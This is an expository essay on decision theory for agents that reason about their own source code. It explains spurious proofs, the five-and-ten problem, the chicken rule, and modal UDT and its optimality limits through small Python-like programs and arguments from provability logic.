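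Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow causal decision theory, so in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma they defect even against exact copies of themselves. They also start with a program that gives the outcome of each action they might take. Such a program is easy to write for an ordinary game, because the rules list the players and their moves. An agent that has only the text of `world()` must first work out what would happen if it took an action it will not take.

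## How can an agent compare actions when only one of them is possible?

A deterministic agent program takes exactly one action. If `agent()` returns 1, the sentence "`agent()` returns 2" contradicts the source code, just as "7 is even" contradicts arithmetic. But to choose well, the agent needs to know what `world()` would return if `agent()` returned 2.

### What follows from a false premise

In ordinary logic, "if p, then q" holds whenever p is false or q is true, so a false premise implies anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* lists this among the "paradoxes of material implication". For an agent that returns 1, the sentence "if `agent()` returns 2, then `world()` returns 1,000" is true, and so is the same sentence with a billion in place of 1,000.

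Conditional probabilities don't help either. The probability of a payoff given an action is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the action. If the agent certainly won't take the action, that is zero divided by zero. Soares and Fallenstein see a deeper problem, which remains even if the action has some small probability. Conditioning on the action brings in whatever might actually have caused the agent to take it, and those causes are irrelevant to the choice.

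Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible, and the standard view is that all such conditionals are true. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, objects that some conditionals about computability are true and others false. For example, it is true that if a program could decide which formulas of logic are valid, a program could also solve the halting problem, but false that a program could then also decide every truth of arithmetic. An agent would need to distinguish between conditionals about its own actions in a similar way. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, requires a theory of counterpossibles, and that proponents of functional decision theory admit they have no satisfactory one.

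### An agent that searches for proofs

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* does without such a theory. Slepnev let it use the ordinary "if", but act only on implications that it can prove:

```
def agent():
    best_action, best_payoff = 1, -infinity
    for proof in all_PA_proofs(max_length):
        if proof shows "agent() == A implies world() == U":
            if U > best_payoff:
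                best_action, best_payoff = A, U
    return best_action
```

The first line sets a default action. The loop checks every proof up to a fixed length. Whenever a proof links an action to a higher payoff than any found so far, the agent stores that action and payoff. It returns the stored action only after checking all the proofs. In the quoted sentence, `agent()` stands for the agent's own source code, which the quine trick supplies.

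In Newcomb's problem, short proofs from the text of `world()` alone show that `world()` returns 1,000,000 if `agent()` returns 1, and 1,000 if `agent()` returns 2. The agent will return 1, taking only the closed box, if no other proof links an action to a different payoff.

A reader of the post explained why none does. Call the action that the agent returns *x* and the other action *y*. PA proves only truths, so the only payoff it can link to *x* is the one that `world()` returns. Suppose PA linked two different payoffs to *y*. Then "`agent()` returns *y*" would imply the contradiction that `world()` returns two different numbers. A contradiction implies anything, so a few more lines would prove that *y* yields a trillion dollars. The agent would find this proof too and return *y*, but we assumed that it returns *x*. Each action therefore has only one provable payoff, the one in the short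 proofs, and the agent returns 1. The argument requires a limit on proof length high enough to allow the short proofs and the few extra lines.

The agent cannot use this argument to prove that it will return 1. If it could, it could also prove that it doesn't return 2. Since a false premise implies anything, it could then prove that returning 2 yields a trillion dollars, and it would return 2. The argument depends on PA being consistent, which PA cannot prove. An outside observer who trusts PA can use the argument to predict the agent. PA can still prove what the agent does through a step-by-step record of its whole run, but that proof is far too long for the agent's search to reach.

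Slepnev warned that the method fails if one agent uses it to reason about another. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example. A world pays 3 for the action High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and a program always returns Low. A proof searcher looks for that program's best action, trying the highest payoff first. PA easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the searcher considers Med before High, it names Med as the best action. This doesn't happen when the searcher studies itself, because it would then take the action that PA had proved it would not take.

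### Controlling a program without inputs

Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* explains how the agent can control the output of `world()` even though `world()` takes no input, and argues that an explicit input can mislead the agent. `world3(action)` is a version of `world2()` that takes the agent's choice as an input. An agent that treats this input as its only influence makes the same mistake as the substitution recipe and takes both boxes. Nesov recommends writing the call to `agent()` back into the program, so that the agent has to work out for itself everything that depends on its choice.

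For `world2()`, the agent can prove a sentence that joins the same two implications as for `world()`. Nesov calls this sentence a moral argument for returning 1, because proving it justifies the action. One implication has a false premise and so gives no information about the world, but the agent cannot prove which one. When the agent returns 1, it makes the first premise true, and it follows that `world2()` returns 1,000,000. Nesov calls this ambient control, because the agent influences everything that follows from a statement about its action, not just one place in the program.

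The agent changes nothing in this process. A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that an agent that proves the implication and then takes the action has in effect shown that `world()` returned 1,000,000 all along. Another commenter said that the method shows what follows from the action taken, but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and doubted that asking the latter had any clear meaning beyond its role in the search.

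The same commenter described a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements and misleads an agent without being wrong. Suppose `world()` returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 if it returns 2. The function assigns a probability of 99% to "if the agent returns 1, it gets 1" and to "if the agent returns 2, it gets 5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. The second statement is true because it describes what happened, and the first is true because its premise, that the agent returns 1, is false.

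### The five-and-ten problem

Requiring proof as well as truth doesn't exclude this kind of misleading statement. The standard example is an agent that only wants money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. *5-and-10*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2026, describes an informal version. The agent knows that it always maximises money, so it reasons that if it chose the $5, the $5 would have to be worth more than the $10. It concludes that it should choose the $5.

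*Embedded Agency* has a formal version, in which the world simply returns the agent's choice:

```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    for proof in all_PA_proofs(max_length):
        if proof shows "agent() == 5 implies world() == x, and
                        agent() == 10 implies world() == y", with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

If the length limit is high enough, the agent returns 5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to return 10.

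Let P be the sentence "if `agent()` returns 5, `world()` returns 5, and if `agent()` returns 10, `world()` returns 0". Suppose P has a proof within the length limit. Then the search finds this proof or an earlier one of the same form, and the agent returns 5. The first half of P is true because `world()` also returns 5, and the second half is true because the agent does not return 10. So if P has a proof, P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning from the source code, and by Löb's theorem it then proves P. (This step requires a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Duclaux and colleagues state.) The agent therefore finds a proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and it takes the $5.

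This is a spurious proof, valid only because the agent doesn't take the $10. More computing time makes the error more likely, because a search with a very low limit would miss the proof and the agent would take the $10 by default. The agent can't correct the error through experience either, because it never takes the $10 and never sees the result.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a proof of P might exist without being the first relevant proof that the agent finds. If an earlier proof favoured the $10, the agent would stop there. This doesn't help the agent above, which ignores every proof that favours the $10. *Embedded Agency* concedes that this asymmetry is something of a cheat. The order of the search does matter for an agent that acts on whichever comparison it proves first. Nesov replied to the objection by describing the problem as a test for decision procedures,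 not an inevitable failure.

The asymmetry could arise in practice. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein considered an agent that abandons its fallback action only if it finds a proof that another action is better. Many practical agents might work like this, since they can't expect to prove that any action is the best possible. If the fallback is to take the $10, a spurious proof can lead such an agent to take the $5 instead. An agent that only needs to reach a fixed payoff, such as 7, avoids this problem. It looks for a proof that a single action yields at least 7, then takes that action. Because it takes the action, the premise of the implication is true, and so is the conclusion. But this agent never compares actions, so it may settle for 7 when 10 is available.

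### How the search order decides

Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) shows how the order in which an agent searches can determine which action it takes. (UDT is updateless decision theory.) For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one it can prove, using a halting oracle to check whether a proof exists. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

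Suppose the agent tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent would then store 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, so it would not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. Now suppose the agent tries 10 first for the $10 bill. A proof that it won't take the $10 would make it store 10 for that bill and take it, so a sound system has no such proof, and the agent takes the $10.

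The first argument works only if PA can verify the search order. If it worked for any order, the same reasoning would let PA prove both that the agent takes the $5 and that it takes the $10.

### A spurious proof from an honest prover

Slepnev constructed a case in March 2012 in which the agent doesn't search at all at first. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, another program supplies a proof, and the agent checks it before acting:

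```
def world():
    if agent(prover()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10

def agent(proof):
    if proof is valid and shows, for some a and u,
            "agent(prover()) == a implies world() == u, and
             agent(prover()) != a implies world() <= u":
        return a
    return an action chosen in some other way
```

An agent can choose a worse action even if it requires a proof that its action is at least as good as every alternative. Let X be the sentence "if the agent returns 1, `world()` returns 5, and if it doesn't, `world()` returns at most 5". The program `prover()` searches all proofs until it finds one of X. If X has a proof, `prover()` finds it, and the agent accepts it and returns 1. The world then returns 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. PA can therefore prove that if X has a proof, X is true, so by Löb's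 theorem PA proves X. The agent receives a valid proof that action 1 is best and gets 5 instead of 10.

Slepnev needed a program that generates the proof because the proof has to mention what the agent does when given that same proof. A fixed text can't do this by quoting itself, since no text can contain a full copy of itself plus further statements.

The example works because `prover()` looks for one particular sentence and the agent acts on the first valid proof it receives. The exhaustive agent of 2010 is harder to mislead because it would continue searching, find the genuine proof that the other action yields 10, and combine it with the spurious one to derive a contradiction.

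A spurious proof can mislead an agent even if nobody designed the problem to do so. Suppose the branch that returns 10 first performs a long computation. The genuine proof has to trace that computation, but the spurious proof can skip it because the agent never reaches the branch. A prover that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action, even though the proof doesn't depend on what the branch returns.

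Opponents could exploit spurious proofs in competitive games. *Decision Theories* describes a hypothetical tournament in which programs read each other's code. If a programmer published an entry in advance, rivals might write programs that led it to find spurious proofs against every move except the one they wanted.

### Adding a small chance of error

If the agent occasionally takes an unintended action, every action has positive probability, so every conditional expectation is defined. In Newcomb's problem, the comparison then depends on whether the agent and the predictor's copy of it make their errors together.

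Suppose the agent intends to take only the closed box, but each run of it, including the predictor's, has an independent 1% chance of returning the wrong action. When the agent takes both boxes by mistake, there is still a 99% chance that the predictor's run returned 1. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $991,000 on average, and taking one is worth $990,000, so an agent that compares these figures will decide to take both. If the two runs always err together, taking both boxes is worth only $1,000, and taking one is better. But to specify that the runs err together, the programmer has to mark both places where the agent's decision occurs, and finding those places was part of the agent's task.

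*Embedded Agency* adds two objections. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. Second, an agent's errors may not show what would happen if it chose the same action deliberately. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect going right to turn out badly, because a damaged agent would do many other things badly too. If it always goes left because of that expectation, it has made a mistake. An agent that deliberately tries each action now and then could learn better over many similar games, but `world()` may offer only one choice.

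*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) allows an action's probability to be zero. When an agent considers an action that its policy never takes, it infers that it is in a universe other than the actual one. Other agents may respond differently there, because their policies can be related to its own. Under this rule, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But the result depends on which other universes the agent considers, and the actual world's source code doesn't determine that.

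*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* leaves out events that the agent is certain won't happen. On this view, "you should have done B" is usually advice for similar choices in future. That may be a good account of how people talk, but an agent that already knew which action was possible would have no other actions to compare it with.

### Trusting the shortest proof

In the plain five-and-ten problem, the genuine proofs are very short, so an agent that searches for proofs in order of length and acts on the first comparison it proves takes the $10. Slepnev's long branch shows how this can fail. According to *Embedded Agency*, spurious proofs hardly grow when the world becomes harder to predict, because they can bypass the complicated part.

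Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof length could still identify genuine consequences. Roughly, if PA proves that one statement implies another, and any proof that it implies the opposite is much longer, then the shorter proof gives the real consequence. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers with these two programs:

```
def world():
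    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if PA proves "agent() == 1 implies world() == 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Since PA is consistent, action 1 should yield 10. But PA proves that it yields 0. To see why, suppose that the agent returns 1 and `world()` does not return 0. Then PA must be consistent. The agent returned 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves that returning 1 yields 10. PA also proves that the search succeeded, and so that the agent returns 1. PA therefore proves that `world()` returns 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which contradicts the consistency of PA. So PA proves that if the agent returns 1, `world()` returns 0.

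PA cannot prove the opposite, because it cannot prove its own consistency, and if PA were inconsistent, the agent would return 1 and get 0. The conjecture would therefore imply that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent.

If the agent's search has a length limit *n*, the length of the spurious proof grows only logarithmically with *n*. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than *n*, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. The spurious proof is therefore shorter. Its conclusions follow from the cause of the action, the successful search, but the agent needs to know what follows from the action itself in order to choose.

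### Leaving out the agent's code

*Decision Theories* considers keeping the agent from reasoning about its own code by forbidding any step in which it deduces its own action. But no program can recognise every such step, because a statement about the agent's action can also be written as a seemingly unrelated statement about numbers.

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* replaces the agent with a copy whose choice in this situation is fixed. To evaluate taking the $10, the agent proves what the world returns when the copy's choice is fixed at 10. Because these proofs are about an almost constant program, a self-fulfilling argument can't arise, so the agent takes the $10.

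A commenter replied that this is essentially causal decision theory. The post acknowledges a drawback when programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma can read each other's source. As with substitution, a conditional cooperator would see only a fixed choice and would therefore defect, so the agent would defect too. The agent would also no longer recognise an `agent2()` written in different code.

### Changing the logic

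Relevance logics reject the rule that a false statement implies everything. In such a logic, the second half of the proof of P above would fail, because "the agent doesn't return 10" would no longer be enough to show that returning 10 yields 0.

Relevance logic removes one route to spurious proofs, but probably not all of them. The counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture uses the supposed action at every important step, and its error is in the direction of the reasoning, so requiring relevance does not obviously block it. An agent would also need a relevance logic strong enough to prove the ordinary facts about programs that its choice depends on.

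*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole problem to using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one. If that is right, the agent needs a new conditional more than a weaker logic. Soares and Fallenstein were unsure whether a satisfactory general method for reasoning about counterpossibles exists. Philosophers are still looking for one, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

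Another option is to weaken the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include self-referring sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this. These two logics let agents reason consistently about their own beliefs, but an agent would still need a rule for comparing its actions.

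### Threatening to do the impossible

A 2023 proposal keeps both PA and the ordinary "if". The agent looks for proofs of limited length that link actions to payoffs, and follows the chicken rule by taking any action it proves it won't take.

Suppose the shortest proof that links some action to any payoff has *n* steps. Then PA cannot prove within *n* steps that the agent won't take the action. If it could, the agent would find the proof and take the action, so PA would have proved something false. The agent therefore cannot link the action to an arbitrary payoff by first proving that it won't take the action and then reasoning from the false premise that it does. For extra safety, the agent can spend another hundred steps looking for proofs that it won't take the action.

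*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* objects that spurious proofs can use facts that merely accompany the action. Suppose brain scans prove that an agent will imagine the number 5, and that it always imagines the number it is about to choose and no other. Choosing 10 would then imply a contradiction, and therefore any payoff, even though nobody had separately proved that the agent won't choose 10. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the same contradiction proves in one more step that the agent won't choose 10, and the rule catches this if the search continues that far.

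Deciding how far to continue the search is harder. Suppose the genuine proof for an action takes a million steps, because it has to trace a long computation, and a spurious proof takes a thousand. Together they prove that the agent won't take the action, but this combined proof is more than a million steps long. An agent that stops searching a hundred steps after finding the spurious proof never reaches the combined one. To choose a safe limit, the agent would have to know the length of the genuine proof before finding it.

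## Does a halting oracle let the agent choose well in every problem?

With a halting oracle, the agent no longer has to guess how far to search for proofs. Nesov formulated the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately performs any action that implies an absurdity. He and Slepnev then combined the rule with a halting oracle in 2011, and Slepnev described the result in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

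### An agent in three steps

```
def agent():
    for a in actions:                              # step 1: the chicken rule
        if PA proves "agent() != a":
            return a
    for a in actions:                              # step 2
        find a payoff u such that
            PA proves "agent() == a implies world() == u"
        if there is none, give up
    return the action with the highest payoff found    # step 3
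```

In the second step, the agent searches for a proof only if the oracle confirms that one exists.

Two lemmas show that this agent takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that PA proves the right payoff for each action from the text of `world()` alone, as with the 2010 agent.

The second lemma is that PA proves no other payoffs. Suppose PA also proved that returning 1 yields 42. Then returning 1 would imply that `world()` returns two different numbers, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't return 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent return 1, so PA would have proved something false. The same argument applies to action 2. Therefore, if PA is sound, the agent gets past the first step, finds only the two correct payoffs, and returns 1.

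Slepnev first wrote that a wrong payoff would make PA inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. The distinction affects what the agent does. Suppose it uses PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", a system that is consistent but unsound. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, so this system proves that a proof of "`agent()` does not return 1" exists. The chicken rule checks action 1 first, so the system also proves that the agent returns 1, and therefore that it doesn't return 2. But because the system is consistent, it has no actual proof that the agent doesn't return 1. The agent moves on to action 2, finds the proof that it won't take that action, takes it, and gets $1,000.

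PA cannot prove the second lemma, because it never proves that a sentence has no proof. The agent depends on this limitation. PA could prove what the length-limited agent does from a record of its run, but here any run that gets past the chicken rule includes the oracle's answer that certain proofs don't exist, which PA can never prove. So PA cannot prove which action the agent takes, even though the agent is deterministic.

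Slepnev could therefore define what makes the agent's choice optimal, which is difficult when only one action is possible. If PA proves that some action is the best, the agent takes it. This standard depends on the proof system, but not on an arbitrary number such as a length limit.

If some action has no provable payoff, the original instructions tell the agent to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". A reader proposed counting such actions as worth zero. Slepnev agreed that this would work but didn't want to call the agent optimal, because worlds with such actions often come from games between players in different positions. The proof for Newcomb's problem carries over to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. But the discussion below the post describes games between different programs as moderately difficult and games with different payoffs as very difficult. It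 also lists an unsolved problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent can run the program that predicts it.

### Replacing the oracle with logic

The agent uses the oracle only to find out which statements have proofs. Logicians already had a theory of such questions, called provability logic or GL (for Gödel and Löb). It adds the symbol □ to "and", "or" and "not", together with a few rules, including Löb's theorem. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the theorems of GL are exactly the general laws of provability that PA can prove about itself. GL is also decidable, meaning a program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. So if we can write the agent and the world as formulas of GL, an ordinary computer can work out what happens.

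The agent and the world refer to each other, so their formulas form a system of equations. GL's fixed-point theorem guarantees a unique solution if every circular reference passes through a □. For example, the program `seeker()` corresponds to the equation "P if and only if □P", whose only solution is that P is true. The equation "P if and only if not □P" also has one solution, the sentence "PA is consistent". The world can run the agent without violating the theorem's condition, as long as the agent only proves things about the world.

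Slepnev's agent for this setting goes by the name modal UDT. It assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and searches through them from best to worst:

```
def agent():
    for outcome in outcomes:                       # best first
        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "agent() == a implies outcome":
                return a
    return a default action
```

The agent no longer needs a separate chicken rule because its search order has the same effect. When choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, it first looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields $10. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $5, it would also prove that taking the $5 yields $10, since a false premise implies anything. The agent would then take the $5, and PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so no such proof exists. The agent then looks for a proof that taking the $10 yields $10, finds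 one, and takes the $10.

Benson-Tilsen proved a theorem about the agents described earlier that store the first payoff they can prove for each action. The only strategy that guarantees such an agent the highest payoff in every world is to start with a payoff for each action that is at least as high as any the world could return.

Otherwise, the argument from Löb's theorem that kept an agent from taking the $10 bill can apply to the action with the lowest starting payoff. If another action actually yields more than that starting payoff, the agent passes over the action with the lowest starting payoff, even if taking it would have yielded far more.

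### The optimality theorem and its condition

To compare modal UDT with other programs, we treat a decision problem as a world with a gap where we can put different agents. Fallenstein proved in 2014 that, under two conditions, modal UDT can get the best outcome available to any agent.

The first condition is that the problem is provably extensional, which means GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This holds if the world only runs the agent and doesn't depend on what PA can prove about it.

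The agent may also need a stronger proof system than PA. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence that lets modal UDT perform optimally when added to PA as an axiom. One such sentence lists the outcome of each action.

With the list as an axiom, the system proves that the best action leads to the best achievable outcome. The agent searches outcomes from best to worst, so it finds this proof unless it has already stopped at another one. It can't have stopped at a proof that some action leads to an even better outcome, because it would then take that action and, since the system is sound, get more than any agent can. If it stopped at a proof that a different action leads to the same outcome, it does equally well.

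In the world described in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 yields 5. This problem is extensional, since everyone who takes action 1 gets 10. But modal UDT based on PA proves that it would get 0 from action 1, so it takes action 2. If we add the axiom "PA is consistent", the agent immediately proves that action 1 yields 10, and takes it.

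Adding a list of outcomes as an axiom is a strong assumption, because the list contains the answer. Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* assumes less. It shows that modal UDT gets at least as much as any rival decision theory that can be written in GL, provided that the problem is provably extensional and modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and what it gets. Modal UDT can then prove that taking the rival's action would lead to the same outcome, so it either takes that action or first finds one that is at least as good.

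Replies to the post simplified this further by noting that the added axioms don't have to mention the problem, because a strong enough statement of consistency is enough. One can add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, then the axiom that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. After finitely many steps, every sentence built only from □ and the ordinary connectives becomes provable or refutable. The replies cite a book by the logician George Boolos for this result. Fallenstein also checked that the theorem holds for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

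No single level of consistency is high enough for every problem, though. The theorem also fails for worlds that predict the agent by proof instead of running it. For example, one world could give a prize if PA proves that the agent returns 1, and another if PA proves that the agent returns 2. A program that always returns 1 wins the first prize, and a program that always returns 2 wins the second. But no decision theory written in GL that chooses based on what PA can prove about the world wins in both worlds.

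This is because if PA were inconsistent, the answer to every question of the form "does PA prove this?" would be yes. The agent would then get the same answers in both worlds and do the same thing. PA can prove this conditional. Suppose an agent won both prizes. PA would prove that the agent returns 1 in one world and 2 in the other, so PA could prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

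### Objections to playing chicken

The chicken rule gives an agent reliable proofs about actions it won't take, but does so by keeping the agent from predicting itself. Benson-Tilsen calls this sabotage of the agent's self-knowledge and doubts that an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule also fits poorly with probabilities. The obvious probabilistic version is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this might raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal. Conditioning on such an event is hardly better than conditioning on an impossible one. Still, the theorem about search orders suggests that an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs may have to accept a handicap like this. Benson-Tilsen sees this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic.

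Another objection, from 2013, concerns two almost identical agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their code differs only in the order in which the chicken rule checks the actions. The first agent checks cooperation first, and the second checks defection first. Exact copies cooperate in this game, but the first of these agents cannot prove that cooperating would earn it 2 points.

PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that each agent takes neither action, and both agents would follow the chicken rule at their first check. The first would cooperate, the second would defect, and the first would get 0. A proof that cooperating yields 2 would exclude this case and so prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. Similarly, the second agent cannot prove that defecting yields 1, because in the inconsistent case it defects against a cooperator and gets 3.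 The proof therefore fails because the agents' chicken rules differ, even though neither agent ever applies the rule.

Two repairs don't help much. The first is to have the agent go through PA's theorems in order and respond to the first one that rules out an action. But two agents that list the theorems in different orders may still respond to different ones, unless PA proves that they won't. The second is to drop the chicken rule and have the agent look at every provable statement of the form "if `agent()` returns *a*, the payoff is at least *u*". The agent takes the action with the highest *u*, or returns an error if there is no highest. Suppose PA proves that this agent returns an error. Then PA proves that the agent takes no action, so it proves the statement for every action *a* and every *u*. There is no highest *u*, and the agent returns an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves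 that the agent returns an error, and so the agent does return one.

### Odd counterfactuals

Fallenstein raised a deeper objection with a variant of the five-and-ten problem:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 0 if PA proves "agent() != 1" else 10
    return 5
```

A sound system never proves that an agent won't take an action it does take, so any agent that takes action 1 gets 10. A program that simply returns 1 gets 10, but modal UDT based on PA returns 2 and gets 5.

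Let Q be the sentence "if `agent()` returns 1, `world()` returns 0". The agent searches for proofs that an action yields 10, then 5, then 0. It can always prove that action 2 yields 5, so it returns 1 only if it finds a proof that action 1 yields 10 or 5. Suppose that the agent returns 1 and that Q has a proof. Then PA proves both that action 1 yields 10 or 5 and that it yields 0, so PA proves that the agent doesn't return 1. Action 1 yields 0 when PA proves this, so if Q has a proof, Q is true. PA can formalize this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

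This happens because of how the chicken rule lets the agent consider actions it won't take. PA cannot prove that everything it proves about the agent is true, and the agent takes action 1 only in the imaginary case where PA has proved something false about it. The agent therefore evaluates action 1 by what would happen if PA had proved that the agent won't take it. In most problems this doesn't affect the payoff, but here the payoff depends on whether PA has proved that.

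One reply is that the optimality theorem doesn't cover this problem, since the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on its action. The proof also fails if the agent uses a stronger system while the world still depends on what PA can prove. One commenter, without much conviction, defended the agent's reasoning by suggesting that it may be consistent to think "if I freely chose this action, arithmetic would be inconsistent, and I would get nothing".

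Fallenstein answers that the agent has no warning that anything is wrong. When PA cannot prove what an action would yield, an observer can see that the agent lacks information and shouldn't expect a good choice. In this world, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, and the agent picks the higher one, which is optimal by Slepnev's standard. I think the objection succeeds against that standard, because a choice that is optimal according to PA can still be bad if what PA proves about the other actions is wrong.

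A comment on the 2011 post had already raised a different reservation about the chicken rule, which ensures that PA yields a consistent account of every possible action and so appears to construct counterfactual worlds. According to the comment, a programmer could get the same accounts by replacing the agent with an equivalent program whose behaviour cannot be determined in PA. But the programmer would have to find every instance of the agent in the world, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem.

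### Problems aimed at one program

Even an agent with perfect counterfactuals could not be the best agent in every problem. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 post by the LessWrong user drnickbone, made this point about timeless decision theory (TDT). In TDT, a relative of updateless decision theory, an agent chooses as though it determined the output of every copy of its own computation.

A problem can openly handicap TDT, for example by having Omega leave the closed box empty whenever it detects a TDT agent. Such a test doesn't measure the quality of a decision theory, because one can rig a test in favour of any theory. One commenter imagined "Alphabetic Decision Theory", which takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. This theory looks excellent if Omega pays the theory's followers $1,000 and tortures everyone else.

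In the first of the post's own, subtler problems, Omega truthfully announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took only the closed box, Omega put $1,000,000 in it, and otherwise nothing. The open box holds $1,000 as usual. A TDT agent reasons that its choice must match the simulated agent's, so it takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Omega doesn't check who is choosing, so the boxes have the same contents for everyone. If Omega raised the amount in the open box towards $1,000,000, the agent that takes both boxes would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

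The general version fits in a few lines. Choose any decision program that always returns one of two actions, and let `victim()` be that program applied to this very world:

```
def world():
    if agent() == victim():
        return 1
    return 2
```

If the agent is the chosen program, the two calls return the same action and the agent gets 1. A trivial program that always takes the other action gets 2. So for every decision program there is a problem in which a trivial program does better. Fallenstein formalised these as "evil" problems in provability logic. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that the chosen program has a definite action, and the problem is provably extensional because the world only compares actions.

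This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem. Modal UDT with a given set of axioms loses on its own evil problem, but a version with stronger axioms can prove what the weaker one does and take the other action. The stronger version has its own evil problem, and so on without end.

The victim also doesn't make a mistake in the usual sense. If it had returned the other action, `victim()` would have returned that action too, and the payoff would still have been 1. Only a different program in its place would have done better. The optimality theorem is based on comparing different programs, while an agent deciding what to do compares the actions it could take.

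### Choosing at random

An agent with a private coin can avoid some of these traps. If the victim in the program above chooses each action with equal probability, every agent matches it half the time, so all agents do equally well.

The second problem in *Problematic Problems for TDT* is designed to be hard for such agents. Omega calculates how likely a TDT agent is to take each of ten boxes and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one. If several boxes tie, it uses the lowest-numbered of them. The TDT agent can do no better than choose uniformly, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Any other agent can work out that the money is in box 1 and take that box. Omega can make the TDT agent's chance as low as it likes by adding more boxes.

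Another suggestion was to excuse an agent that loses only because its rival can compute more. The rival has to work out what the agent does, so it must compute for longer than the agent. On this view, a good decision theory only has to do as well as a rival whose choice it already knows. The standard's proposer soon found a counterexample in which Omega simulates the agent after telling it what the rival does, and fills the boxes accordingly.

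### What would make a problem fair

All of these results depend on what counts as a fair problem. Discussion of drnickbone's post started from a criterion by Yudkowsky, who had proposed TDT. Under this criterion, a problem is fair if its outcome depends on what an agent does and what others predict it will do, but not on what the agent is. Provable extensionality is stricter because it allows only the action to matter. The evil problems meet both criteria, although they seem designed to defeat one program.

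Several commenters argued that the problems are unfair because the agents don't have the same information. Every agent except TDT can tell that it isn't the simulated one. TDT can't, because of the decision theory it uses, and no choice it makes could change that. But fairness would then depend on what each agent can infer about itself, which is harder to define than a payoff that depends on actions.

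It would also create a loophole. Suppose two programs, Alice and Bob, differ only in a source code comment that gives the program's name. If Omega simulated Alice, Bob can see that he is not the simulation, take both boxes, and get $1,001,000, although Omega could simulate Bob instead. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, Alice and Bob should recognise that they reason identically and cooperate. One commenter argued that Bob can take both boxes in the first problem and still cooperate with Alice in the second, because in the second each faces a program that differs from it in the same way. The post's author feared that programs that distinguish themselves from each other so readily would end up cooperating only with exact copies.

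A further example removes the difference in information by making both types of agent equally likely to be simulated. Omega flips a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a causal one, and fills the closed box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The TDT agent takes only the closed box and gets $500,000 on average, but the causal agent still does better, averaging $501,000 by taking both.

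A commenter replied that the causal agent is nevertheless making the worse choice. If it took only the closed box, the box would always be full and both agents would get $1,000,000. Its policy costs each of them about half a million dollars. On this reading, the agents should be judged by how much each could have gained by choosing differently, not by how they rank against each other. Another participant proposed defining the troublesome problems this way, as those in which the best an agent can do differs from the best that anyone can do.

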